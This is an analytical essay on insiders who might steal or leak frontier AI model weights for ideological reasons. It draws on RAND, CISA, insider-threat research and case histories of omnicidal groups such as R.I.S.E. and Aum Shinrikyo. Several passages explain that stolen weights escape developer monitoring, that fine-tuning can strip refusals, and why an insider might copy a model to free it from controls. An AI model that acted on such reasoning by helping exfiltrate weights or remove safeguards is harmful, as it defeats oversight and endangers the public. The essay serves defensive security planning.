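# Ideologically motivated insiders and the theft or release of AI model weights

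## What model weights are and why insiders matter

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Security planning tends to start with foreign governments and criminal hackers, but an employee or contractor who already has access could also take or publish the weights. An ideologically motivated insider is one who would do so because of a belief about what is right or necessary, with little or no financial motive.

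There is no publicly known case of an insider stealing or releasing AI model weights for ideological reasons. But religious and radical environmentalist groups that wanted to kill people on a huge scale have sought skilled help, and trusted employees in other fields have broken their employers' rules on principle. Whether those cases are a fair guide to AI companies depends partly on what someone who stole model weights would get.

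### What a copy is worth

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs a prediction. The weights are the numbers each layer multiplies by, and they set how strongly each part of the model affects the next. A program sets the weights during training by showing the model an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. The weights therefore contain what the model has learned about subjects such as chemistry and programming, as well as its tendency to refuse certain requests.

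Good weights are expensive to produce. In a study of how to protect them, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

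Running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. This comparison slightly understates a thief's costs, because the half-cent figure assumes suitable hardware, which someone has to own or rent. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the plan of its layers. Neither the hardware nor the architecture would cost nearly as much as training.

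RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which is small for something so expensive. RAND says this size helps defenders, because a company can notice terabytes being transferred more easily than a few documents. An engineer could take the model's architecture out of the building by memorising it, but the weights are far too large to memorise.

Stealing a model's weights frees the thief from the developer's controls, which matters as much as gaining the model's capabilities. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix a flaw for every user at once. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND center behind the study, said in an interview that monitoring no longer matters once the weights are stolen and that further training can remove the model's refusals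 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Much of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers deliberately publish the weights. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to carry similar risks and the stolen models to be more capable on average.

Removing harmful material from the training data is one safeguard that stays in place when a model's weights are copied. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this held up against later tampering ten times better than defences added after training. The model may lose some useful ability, and a developer that expects its model never to leave its servers has less reason to accept that loss.

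No one can recall model weights once they have been copied. After a public release, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but determined users find another host or have already saved the files. A private theft is even harder to undo, because the original stays in place and the owner may not know that a copy exists.

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a theft matters less once newer models overtake the stolen one. Nevo answered that this is partly true for rivalry between countries, though a theft might still save the thief years. But if somebody wants to use the model to do something terrible, Nevo said, the arrival of a better model a few months later changes nothing. The same applies to a destructive ideological thief, although the stolen copy adds very little once anybody can download an open-weight model that is just as good for the purpose.

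### Who counts as an insider, and why they act

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach AI security, uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Nearly everyone who fits the broader definition is harmless, but that definition is more useful for weights because a company has to decide who gets access before anyone has betrayed its trust.

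The few insiders who aren't harmless have large advantages over an outsider. Martin and Mercer point out that such insiders have legitimate access, know the organisation and its security, and may have authority over colleagues. Small doubts about individual employees also add up quickly. In Nevo's example, 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one is loyal. If the 50 are independent of one another, the chance that all of them stay loyal is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 percent.

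The 98 percent figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The result is also very sensitive to it. If each person is 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of a leak among 50 people falls to about 5 percent, though among 1,000 people it is still 63 percent. Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions when the motive is ideological, because colleagues talk and a conviction can spread through a team. If people turn together, the chance of at least one thief goes down for the same average reliability, but the chance of two who would help each other goes up, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on colleagues checking one another.

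Writers on espionage usually explain insiders' motives with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. MICE has no separate category for grievance, although a passed-over employee's wounded pride is close to ego. It also rightly omits recruitment by a state, which describes who is directing the insider rather than why the insider agreed. A foreign service can pay one person, blackmail another, and appeal to the convictions of a third.

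CISA's account of motive is narrower than MICE. It describes intentional threats as harm done for personal benefit or out of a personal grievance. An engineer who publishes weights because they believe no company should own them fits neither description. CISA's page does mention political aims under terrorism, which it defines by violence or the threat of it, and under espionage, which it defines as spying for military, political, strategic or financial advantage. A company that based its programme only on the description of intentional threats would watch for employees with debts or grievances, and could easily overlook a contented employee motivated by ideology.

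A rough test for conviction is to ask whether the person would have acted without the belief. In real cases, the answer is often unclear. Nevo's list of pressures on staff included bribery, extortion and somebody "using an ideology that they believe in", which combines conviction with recruitment. Martin and Mercer accordingly treat outside influence as a matter of degree, from insiders who direct themselves to insiders whom someone else manipulates or coerces.

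A recent prosecution shows how hard it is for outsiders to determine an insider's motive. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. Even if a court accepted every allegation, his motive could be career advancement, money, loyalty to a country, direction by a state, or a combination of these. The charge does not concern model weights, which OpenAI says it keeps out of the code repository that many of its staff share.

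In the case histories that Martin and Mercer draw on, most insiders turned after they joined, and fewer were infiltrators. Known cases may undercount infiltrators because good ones go unnoticed. But if the pattern holds for AI companies, a check at hiring would come too early to catch most of the people it is meant to find.

### Theft, release and whistleblowing

The word "insider" also covers people who use their access in different ways. Theft means taking a private copy of the weights. A group that wants a copy for its own use needs hardware, people who can run the model, and enough discipline to keep quiet. The damage depends on what the group can then do with the model.

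Release means making the weights available to anyone, without permission. It requires much less of a person than theft does, because they don't need an organisation, a plan or a computer able to run the model. Nor do they need to wish anybody harm, since they might just think that everyone should own such a powerful technology. The damage then depends on what strangers do with the weights. A theft can become a release at any time, by choice or through carelessness, but released weights can't be restricted to a few people again.

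Whistleblowing is different from stealing or releasing weights. Bengio and colleagues define it as a member of an organisation disclosing illegal or unethical activities there to internal or external authorities or to the public. Evidence of such activities is something like a concealed test result or a memo that management ignored, whereas a file of weights does not show that anyone did wrong. Whether a disclosure is lawful depends on the country, what the person discloses and who receives it.

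An official who wants to check whether a model is dangerous can test it on the company's own machines. Even if the weights themselves could prove the danger, publishing them would add little evidence and would let anyone use a dangerous model.

Confusing these acts also does harm in the other direction. CISA's list of insider behaviours includes "unauthorized disclosure of information" alongside espionage, terrorism and sabotage. A company that read the list carelessly could treat its safety critics like spies, and people who fear that treatment have less reason to report a colleague who worries them. Sabotage is also distinct from theft and release, since an employee who believes that a model should not exist might prefer to delete it without taking a copy.

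### Arguing from other cases

No ideologically motivated theft of frontier model weights has been publicly documented. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by anyone, for any reason, though RAND had counted one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked and could not be recalled.

A count of zero thefts is weak evidence that the risk is low. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event hasn't occurred in *n* trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies had seen 3,000 person-years of access to frontier weights without a theft. The true rate could still be one theft per 1,000 person-years, and at that rate a company with 200 staff who have access should expect one every five years. The rule also applies only if every theft is detected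 and disclosed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one has commercial reasons to stay quiet.

That leaves reasoning from similar cases, which is ordinary practice in security. RAND, for example, offered analogous examples where it had no direct evidence that attackers had used a method. It also relied on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats.

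The argument for studying violent groups is that they resemble potential weight thieves in two ways. Their aims were extreme enough that ordinary deterrents such as prison or disgrace may have mattered little to them, and they needed something scarce that other people held. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, needed chemists, just as a group that wanted frontier weights would need one of the fairly small number of people with access to them. Such a group has to convert a specialist or find a believer who already is one, and past groups have tried both. Cases of trusted employees who acted alone are also relevant, because their employers gave them access, vetted them in some way, and found out too late.

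The comparison rests on a few cases that became public, which over-represent people who got caught or succeeded spectacularly. The evidence for defenses is also thin. Martin and Mercer, who want AI security to borrow from personnel security, concede that many of that field's established practices have only a limited empirical basis.

The most basic difference is that weights are information, whereas a weapon has to be made. Groups that sought chemical or biological weapons had to produce, store and deliver them, and could fail at each stage. A person with full access to weights only needs to copy them. A group that stole a model to build a weapon would still have to build it, with whatever help the model gave, and would face many of the same obstacles as earlier groups. The history of those groups therefore probably makes weights look harder to obtain than they are, but it is a better guide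 to what a violent group could do with them afterwards. It is a poor guide to both stages of a release, because one person can release weights alone and strangers decide how to use them. The closest precedents for release are employees who leaked documents.

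## Beliefs that have led people to seek mass death

Most terrorists have goals that require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and as Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?*, wrecking global society would have defeated that aim. The same is true of most nationalists and Marxists. A few people have wanted mass death for its own sake or because they believed a better world required it. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a survey of cases for the US National Defense University, Carus (1998) wrote that such groups "are not common, yet they do exist".

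An insider who took model weights to help kill people on that scale would probably hold some version of these groups' beliefs, but one who published weights might be motivated by something quite different, such as beliefs about AI itself.

### Three families of motive

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask why anyone would try to end humanity or civilisation. They argue that among roughly 8 billion people, at least a handful will decide for private reasons, such as despair or delusion, that everyone should die. They are somewhat reassured by how hard it would be for one person to kill everyone. A group could do more, but its members would all have to want much the same thing. Kallenborn and Ackerman think only a shared ideology is likely to make several people want this, and few ideologies could.

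Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ideologies that could plausibly lead people to seek mass death. One is cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world has to be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Versions of it exist on the fringes of Christianity and Islam, in new religious movements, and among people who expect extraterrestrials to rescue them. Some believers think a chosen few will survive to rebuild, while others think all physical life will end and something immortal will remain. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader came to believe that the group had to start the apocalypse he had predicted.

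Kallenborn and Ackerman worry only about active apocalyptic believers, who think they must carry out the destruction themselves. Passive believers, who prepare and wait, are extremely common. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41 percent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and hardly any of them have tried to hasten his return.

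Even with that distinction, the category is loose. Kallenborn and Ackerman include both Aum Shinrikyo and Heaven's Gate. Members of Heaven's Gate believed that the earth was about to be "recycled" and that they could escape by leaving their bodies. In March 1997, 39 of them killed themselves, but they didn't try to kill anyone else. Anyone who expected them to behave like Aum Shinrikyo would have overestimated the danger to outsiders and might have missed the danger to the members.

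Extreme environmentalism is the belief that humans, or at least human civilisation, must be eliminated so that other species can flourish. Kallenborn and Ackerman trace it to deep ecology, a philosophy that rejects the idea of humans as the centre of all value. Many people accept that philosophy without wanting anyone to die. Torres uses a thought experiment to show how the reasoning could extend to extermination. Torres cites an estimate that wild vertebrate populations fell by 52 percent between 1970 and 2010, under human dominance. If a species of cockroach had done the same damage, people would exterminate it. The argument applies to humans only if a human life is worth no more than a cockroach's and nothing short of extermination would help. Most environmentalists reject both premises.

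Strong negative utilitarianism is the view that morality is about reducing suffering and that ending all human life would therefore be kind. When Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote, they knew of no non-state actor who had explicitly adopted it as a platform, but they included it because somebody might act on it.

The two summarised their work for a wider audience in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, where they describe such motives as "by no means common among terrorists". The three families come from a small number of groups and texts, so they are useful for deciding where to look but not for estimating how many dangerous people there are.

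### Why people with the same motive want different things

In a later work, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) grouped the same kind of people by goal: killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or causing human extinction. Torres regards a person's goal as largely independent of their motive.

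Kallenborn and Ackerman classify R.I.S.E., Ted Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front as extreme environmentalists, but the three had different goals. R.I.S.E., a tiny Chicago group, wanted to kill nearly everyone and have a few survivors repopulate the earth. Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilisation. The Gaia Liberation Front called for human extinction, which would have made R.I.S.E.'s plan impossible. A negative utilitarian might also want human extinction without caring about wilderness at all.

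People's goals affect which methods make sense to them. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that R.I.S.E. needed the earth to stay habitable. Torres argues that a negative utilitarian would avoid any method likely to leave survivors in misery, since a failed attempt would add to the suffering it was supposed to end. Somebody who agreed with Kaczynski would probably rather see a frontier AI model destroyed than own a copy of it.

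Real groups are more complicated than either scheme. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) lists several objectives for Aum Shinrikyo, and only one of them, proving a prophecy, was apocalyptic. The others included getting rid of rivals and halting a court ruling, which are the aims of a group that expects to survive.

### R.I.S.E.

Allan Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, were students at a branch of the City Colleges of Chicago. Pera also worked in a hospital laboratory. A case study quoted in Koerner's *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (2013) dates the founding of their group, R.I.S.E., to mid-November 1971. A police informant remembered that the R, S and E stood for Reconstruction, Society and Extermination, but had forgotten what the I stood for.

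Schwandner wrote a six-page manifesto and kept it in a binder in his apartment. He claimed that mankind was destroying itself and the planet, and concluded that the only way to save the environment was for the human race to die out except for a select group who would live in harmony with nature. He also thought the world would be better if it held only a small number of people who agreed on how to deal with its problems. This second belief has little to do with the environment, since someone could want a world without disagreement even if the planet were healthy.

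The group was to repopulate the earth. Each recruit would choose a mate of the opposite sex, and Schwandner reportedly had in mind eight couples.

The plan soon shrank. According to Tucker, the students at first intended to kill the whole population of the world, and later only the residents of five states around Chicago. Killing those tens of millions of people would have left most of humanity alive, but the manifesto's argument depended on nearly everyone dying. Tucker gives no reason for the change. Perhaps the students had begun to realise how little two people could do. If so, they reduced the plan to what seemed possible and still intended mass killing, even though it could no longer achieve its original purpose.

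Police arrested them on 18 January 1972, about two months after the founding. Tucker records that the plot ended when their preparations were discovered. Listverse (2014), a popular trivia site and a weak source, adds that the pair had approached new recruits, who were alarmed and went to the authorities. The informant in Koerner's case study is consistent with that account.

If Listverse is right, the need for recruits was a serious weakness. Two people who wanted a group of sixteen had to find fourteen more. If each person they approached had only a 10 percent chance of reporting them and otherwise agreed to join, the chance of filling the group without a report would be 0.9 to the power of 14, or about 23 percent. The real chance would be much lower, because most people would refuse to help exterminate humanity, so the pair would have to approach more than fourteen.

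*Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?*, a *Chicago Sun-Times* report by Petaque and Braden (1978), describes what happened to the two students next. They skipped bond in March 1972 and reportedly hijacked a private plane from Jamaica to Cuba. Pera said they separated as soon as they arrived. He returned to Chicago in January 1975, surrendered, and received five years' probation. Schwandner never returned. Six hijackers expelled by Cuba told US investigators that he had died in 1974 after the director of La Cabaña prison beat him. One of them had known the dead man by another name, but federal authorities were almost certain he was Schwandner.

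Writers still disagree about why the two plotters did it, even though one of them had written his reasons down. Petaque and Braden described a "fantastic scheme to create a master race", which makes the plot sound like Nazism. Tucker attributed the plot to ecoterrorist ideology and the drug culture of the 1960s, and Koerner to drugs and sexual frustration.

Tucker also looked for traits that such groups shared. A second table in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* lists six: charismatic leadership, no outside constituency, an apocalyptic ideology, being a loner or splinter group, a sense of paranoia and grandiosity, and defensive aggression. R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo each have five. The Weather Underground and the Red Army Faction, left-wing groups whose supposed biological plots Tucker thought probably never existed, each have two. This supports the idea that ordinary political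 groups are less drawn to mass killing, but Tucker selected five real cases before looking for the traits, and the table does not include groups that had most of them and never hurt anybody.

### How rarely misanthropic writing leads to action

R.I.S.E. was unusual even among radical environmentalist groups. Torres notes that the vast majority of environmentalist movements have been peaceful. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters think the planet would be better off without people, asks people to stop having children and rejects violence and coercion.

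The Earth Liberation Front is a harder case because its members committed serious crimes. It began in Britain in 1992 as a network of cells with no central leadership and became best known for arson in the United States, including a fire at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998. The FBI classed some affiliates of the group and of the Animal Liberation Front among the country's most serious domestic terror threats. The Earth Liberation Front's attacks are not known to have killed anyone, and under its guidelines, members were to take precautions against harming any animal, human or not.

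Arson is dangerous, so some of this record must be luck, but there is evidence that choice mattered too. In *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, Carson (2010) concluded that members of these movements weigh the morality of an act before committing it, and that tougher laws can deter them. *On the Radical Cusp*, Beck's study of 84 ecoterrorist events in the United States between 1998 and 2005, placed radical environmentalism on the border between a social movement and militancy. People who still belong partly to a social movement have supporters they could lose by killing people.

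Torres is more worried, noting that the largest group among the front's members was well-educated, technologically literate men. Torres thinks such people might one day use advanced technology to wipe out humanity for the planet's sake. That is possible, but the members' backgrounds could also be a reason for less worry, because these capable people with strong convictions and a willingness to break the law chose to burn buildings rather than attempt mass killing.

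Some of the most violent texts come from people who seem to have done very little to act on them. In its manifesto, the Gaia Liberation Front called humankind an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer" to be removed from the planet. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite it as an example of extreme environmentalism but mention no attack. The manifesto may be at least partly a joke. Its subtitle is "A Modest Proposal", after Jonathan Swift's satire about eating the children of the Irish poor, and the text appeared on the website of the Church of Euthanasia, an American group known for provocative street theatre.

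It is also unclear whether a 1989 notice in the *Earth First! Journal*, headed "Eco-Kamikazes Wanted", was a sick joke or a sincere request. Its author asked for urgent scientific research into a way of eliminating humans while sparing every other species, gave humanity a rude mock-Latin name, and signed off with a slogan about equal rights for other species. A reader looking for permission to kill might not care whether the author was joking.

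Pentti Linkola, an influential Finnish environmentalist who died in 2020, was certainly serious. He said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if he could press a button that would kill millions of people. But he spent much of his life as a fisherman, and set up a foundation that buys old forests to protect them.

Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. His victims were individuals connected, sometimes loosely, with technology and industry, so even he came nowhere near attempting what he hoped for. In his writings he called for a revolution against "the economic and technological basis of the present society" and left open whether it would be violent. He had been sending bombs for 17 years before newspapers published his manifesto, so it came far too late to serve as a warning, although his brother recognised the ideas and the style, which led to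 Kaczynski's arrest.

James Lee more closely fits the common image of a man with a misanthropic philosophy who picks up a weapon. In September 2010 he took hostages with a gun and explosives at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington. He believed that children were future pollution and wanted humans to stop having them. He demanded better television programmes, which assumes that people would be alive to watch them. Police shot him dead after several hours, and no hostage died.

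Torres asks whether such people would press a button that ended humanity or civilisation, and thinks Lee and Kaczynski probably would have, though this can't be checked. The question also leaves out most of the obstacles to turning a belief into a massacre: years of work, the need for help, and plenty of time for second thoughts. Linkola also spoke of a button because it would remove these obstacles. Misanthropic writers may have been harmless partly because they had no easy way to act on their beliefs.

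This makes the record less reassuring about AI companies, because for an insider, copying weights is much closer to pressing a button than making a weapon is.

### Ending life to end suffering

Negative utilitarians try to minimize suffering, whereas ordinary utilitarians try to maximize happiness minus suffering. If total suffering is the sum of what each being suffers, and no being can suffer less than zero, the total is lowest when nobody exists. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would oblige a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race to do so. He called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder".

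How far the argument goes depends on whose suffering counts. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the theory in terms of people, in which case human extinction would be enough. Torres describes it in terms of all the suffering in the universe. On that version, killing only humans could make matters worse, because wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left who might help them. Many people who give priority to suffering also think that killing is wrong in itself, or that violence by people like them would discredit their cause and increase suffering overall. Smart's world-exploder also has a painless method that is certain to work, which no real person has.

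On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The clinic had no patients that day, and its stored embryos survived. The FBI called the bombing an act of terrorism and said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". Federal prosecutors described his views as pro-mortalist and anti-natalist. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring people into existence, usually because life involves suffering that nobody can consent to beforehand. Pro-mortalists go further and think it is better to die than to go on living.

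Prosecutors also charged Daniel Park, whom they accused of sharing these beliefs and supplying Bartkus with explosive materials. Park died in federal custody in June 2025, before he stood trial.

Whether the Bartkus case refutes Kallenborn and Ackerman depends on how literally one reads them. They were writing two years earlier about people who had adopted strong negative utilitarianism as a platform, and prosecutors used other labels for Bartkus. But the labels are a minor difference, because both lines of reasoning hold that life contains suffering, that preventing suffering matters more than anything good in life, and that there should therefore be less life. After this case, it is no longer safe to say that this sort of philosophy exists only in academic seminars and on internet forums.

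The goal was different, though, since a bomb at one clinic could not have ended humanity or noticeably reduced its numbers. Bartkus attacked a place that stood for what he opposed, much as Kaczynski did. If prosecutors were right about Park, the case also supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about groups, because a very unusual shared belief would have brought two people together across several states.

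### Beliefs about AI

Kallenborn and Ackerman briefly discuss insiders in AI, writing that insider threats would become "quite significant" if a radicalised computer scientist could easily build a superintelligence once given access to a large data centre. They have in mind someone with one of the motives above. But they also describe "spoilers", people who damage a safeguard against catastrophe without necessarily wanting the catastrophe. Their example is a radical environmentalist who sabotages a project to cool the climate because it might harm nature. An engineer who published dangerous weights on principle could likewise weaken a safeguard without wanting a catastrophe.

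The belief that AI should be open to everyone might lead an insider to steal or release model weights. People who hold it fear that a handful of companies will control a technology everyone else depends on. They argue that outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws and bias, that users can run it without handing over private data, and that poorer countries and small firms can adapt it to their needs. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that concentrated control of AI is a greater danger than open access. This is a mainstream position, and its supporters can act on it lawfully by building and publishing their own open-weight models. To justify taking an employer's weights, a person must also believe that keeping them secret is wrong enough to outweigh both breaking a promise to the employer and any harm strangers might do with the weights.

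A smaller number of people believe that AI should eventually replace humanity. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn, has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI and not resist it. People who hold this view argue that a mind does not have to be biological to have worth, that parents do not usually mind being surpassed by their children, and that machines could carry on in places where humans cannot live. Succession need not involve anyone's violent death. Someone who thinks it is coming anyway has no need to steal anything, and is more like a passive apocalyptic believer than an active one. An active believer would be someone who thought that the developers' controls were holding back a rightful successor, or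 that a model had interests of its own and copying it would rescue it.

Others believe that AI companies must be stopped. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, note that hundreds of leading scientists, developers and public figures have warned that AI could cause human extinction. They describe ways this might happen, hoping to build public support for prevention. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt. They argue that nobody knows how to give a machine much smarter than humans the right goals, that such a machine could defeat any attempt to correct it, and that competing companies will not stop by themselves. They want an international agreement, and Yudkowsky has rejected violence by individuals.

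For someone with these fears, releasing the weights would usually be self-defeating, because no authority could then shut the model down. Whistleblowing, resignation and protest fit the belief much better, as would sabotage for someone willing to break the law. The exception is an employee whose real grievance is with the company, who might accept the spread of a dangerous model in order to ruin its owner. That employee would sound very much like a colleague who only wanted the work to stop.

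Holding any of these beliefs is not evidence that someone intends to steal or publish weights. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees think AI should be more open, and that one of them will someday release a model for that reason. A manager who suspected all 300 would be wrong about 299 of them.

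## How groups recruited people with skills and access

R.I.S.E. fell apart while its two founders were still looking for recruits. Aum Shinrikyo had physicists, doctors, chemists and, by Japanese government estimates, about $1 billion. It is the best-documented case of a violent group acquiring skilled people, largely because *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012) draws on interviews with several former leaders, some of whom were on death row.

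A group that needs specialist skills or access to a guarded place can convert specialists and later give them different work, win over someone who already has access, or get one of its own members hired. A person in a trusted job can also come to a dangerous belief without any group's involvement. Aum's leaders relied heavily on conversion, and there is much less evidence for the other routes.

### From yoga studio to religious order

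Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, was a nearly blind acupuncturist who had failed to get into university. In February 1984 he opened a small yoga studio in Tokyo. Danzig and colleagues describe some of his first followers as capable young women who felt trapped in office jobs. A year later an occult magazine printed a photograph in which he seemed to float a few inches off the ground, and many people came hoping for similar experiences.

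In 1985 Asahara also began saying he had a mission to save the world. For several years his programme was peaceful. He preached against killing and taught that people could prevent the coming catastrophe if 30,000 of them renounced ordinary life and reached enlightenment. Those who renounced it had to cut off family and friends and give the group everything they owned.

Aum had about 1,300 members in July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Only 390 of the 4,000 had renounced secular life, which was 1.3 percent of the number Asahara said the world needed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Reader's *Globally Aum* (2012) calls Aum one of Japan's smaller and less successful new religions, and treats its failure to attract as many followers as Asahara wanted as a significant factor in its turn to violence. Around August 1988, when Aum opened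 a commune near Mount Fuji, Asahara began promising to save Aum's members instead of everybody.

### What drew scientists and doctors

In *Cults, Charismatic Groups, and Social Systems*, Galanter and Forest (2013) define a "charismatic group" as one whose members share a belief system, stick closely together, follow the group's norms and credit the group or its leader with special or divine power. They write that relative strangers can win commitments from people in such a group in a way that is rare elsewhere. That may explain why people stayed in Aum, but not why a physicist would join.

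Danzig and colleagues profile six leaders who were deeply involved in Aum's weapons programmes. Hideo Murai studied X-rays from stars at Osaka University and worked in research at Kobe Steel. He lost interest in the job after two years, read Aum's publications on yoga and psychic powers, and resigned in 1987. Fumihiro Joyu, who read the magazine with the floating photograph, left Japan's space agency after one month. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who had designed golf courses and housing estates, turned down an offer from a well-known Tokyo company to keep running Aum's Osaka branch.

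Two of the others wanted an explanation for experiences they had had. Tomomasa Nakagawa, who was finishing medical school, slipped into altered states of consciousness without any training, which confused him. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist, had asked his teachers as a child about his feelings of déjà vu and thought their answers were poor. At his first Aum session he had what he took to be an out-of-body experience.

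Aum's male leaders were fascinated by the idea that science could test and prove spiritual experiences. The group claimed that a Kyoto University laboratory had found a special form of DNA in Asahara's blood, though the university had never tested it. New members paid thousands of dollars to drink the blood. Seiichi Endo, the sixth of the leaders, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto, and he suggested that followers consume traces of the guru's body.

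Aum also recruited in more ordinary ways, through yoga and meditation classes on campuses, computer shops, bookshops and noodle restaurants, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). It also repeats a report that Tsuchiya joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. This is doubtful, because Murai did not set up the laboratory until November 1992. Tsuchiya had entered the order in September 1991, after escaping from his parents, who had shut him in at home, and he spent the next year on religious training.

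These six are a biased sample because Danzig and colleagues chose them for their part in the weapons programmes, and people who make weapons tend to have technical training. Former members told Senate investigators that Aum also recruited working-class people to build its factories. Aum had scientists, but this evidence doesn't show that scientists were more likely than other people to join.

The biographies show that the specialists joined for religious reasons and that Aum found a use for their skills later. All but Tsuchiya had joined by February 1988, seven months before the first death that Aum's leaders are known to have concealed. An employer who checked on them that month would have found an interest in yoga and, in some cases, involvement in a strange new religion.

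### Whether technical graduates are more susceptible

The evidence linking technical education to extremism is better for violent Islamist groups. In *Why Are There So Many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of such groups. Of the 178 whose university subject they could establish, 78 (44 percent) had studied engineering. That was several times the share one would expect from the number of engineering students in their home countries.

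Gambetta and Hertog considered four explanations for the excess of engineers. Engineers might have joined early by chance and brought in their friends. Groups might have wanted them for their technical skills. Engineering might attract people who like order and clear answers, and so find a rigid ideology appealing. Or engineers in the Middle East might have been unusually frustrated after working hard for a prestigious degree and finding no suitable job. They favoured a combination of mindset and frustration. They noted that engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, which presumably also had uses for technical skill. They also noted that Saudi Arabia, where engineers could easily find work, didn't show the same excess.

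The mindset explanation is the most disputed. It relies partly on surveys of ordinary graduates, and finding that engineers are on average more conservative or more religious is weak evidence about the very few who join a violent group. More than half the people on the list also had no known university subject, and those whose lives journalists and courts had documented may have been the more prominent members. Marc Sageman had argued in *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004) that people mostly joined the global jihadist movement through friends and relatives. If so, the list could include many engineers because engineering students recruited their friends, rather than because of anything about engineering itself.

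Frustrated ambition is a poor explanation for why skilled people joined Aum. Japan was booming in the late 1980s, and Murai, Joyu and Hayakawa gave up good jobs or good offers. Boredom with a successful career seems a better explanation, at least for Murai. A liking for clear answers fits Tsuchiya and Nakagawa rather well, though such a trait is easy to find in anyone's life when looking for it.

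None of this would help an AI company screen its staff, because most of the people with access to model weights are engineers of some kind, and nearly all engineers are harmless.

### How believers became killers

In late September 1988, an Aum follower called Terayuki Majima accidentally drowned during a training exercise. Aum was applying for legal status as a religious corporation, which would bring tax advantages and some protection from the state, and news of the death could have ruined the application. According to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara called his senior followers together and asked for their opinions. His wife suggested keeping quiet if they could make sure nobody found out, and no one objected. They burned the body and scattered the ashes on a lake.

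Sanae Ouchi saw the burning, was shocked, and told her brother Toshihiro about it. She then confessed this to Asahara, who sent for Toshihiro. Toshihiro admitted that he knew and promised to keep the secret.

Another witness was Majima's close friend Shuji Taguchi, who decided in February 1989 to leave. Asahara feared that Taguchi would go to the police, so he had him tied up in a shipping container and sent five men to ask whether he still meant to go. When they reported that he did, Asahara told them to kill him, and they strangled him with a rope. One of the five, Toshihiro Ouchi, had gone from merely hearing about a concealed accident to committing murder in about five months.

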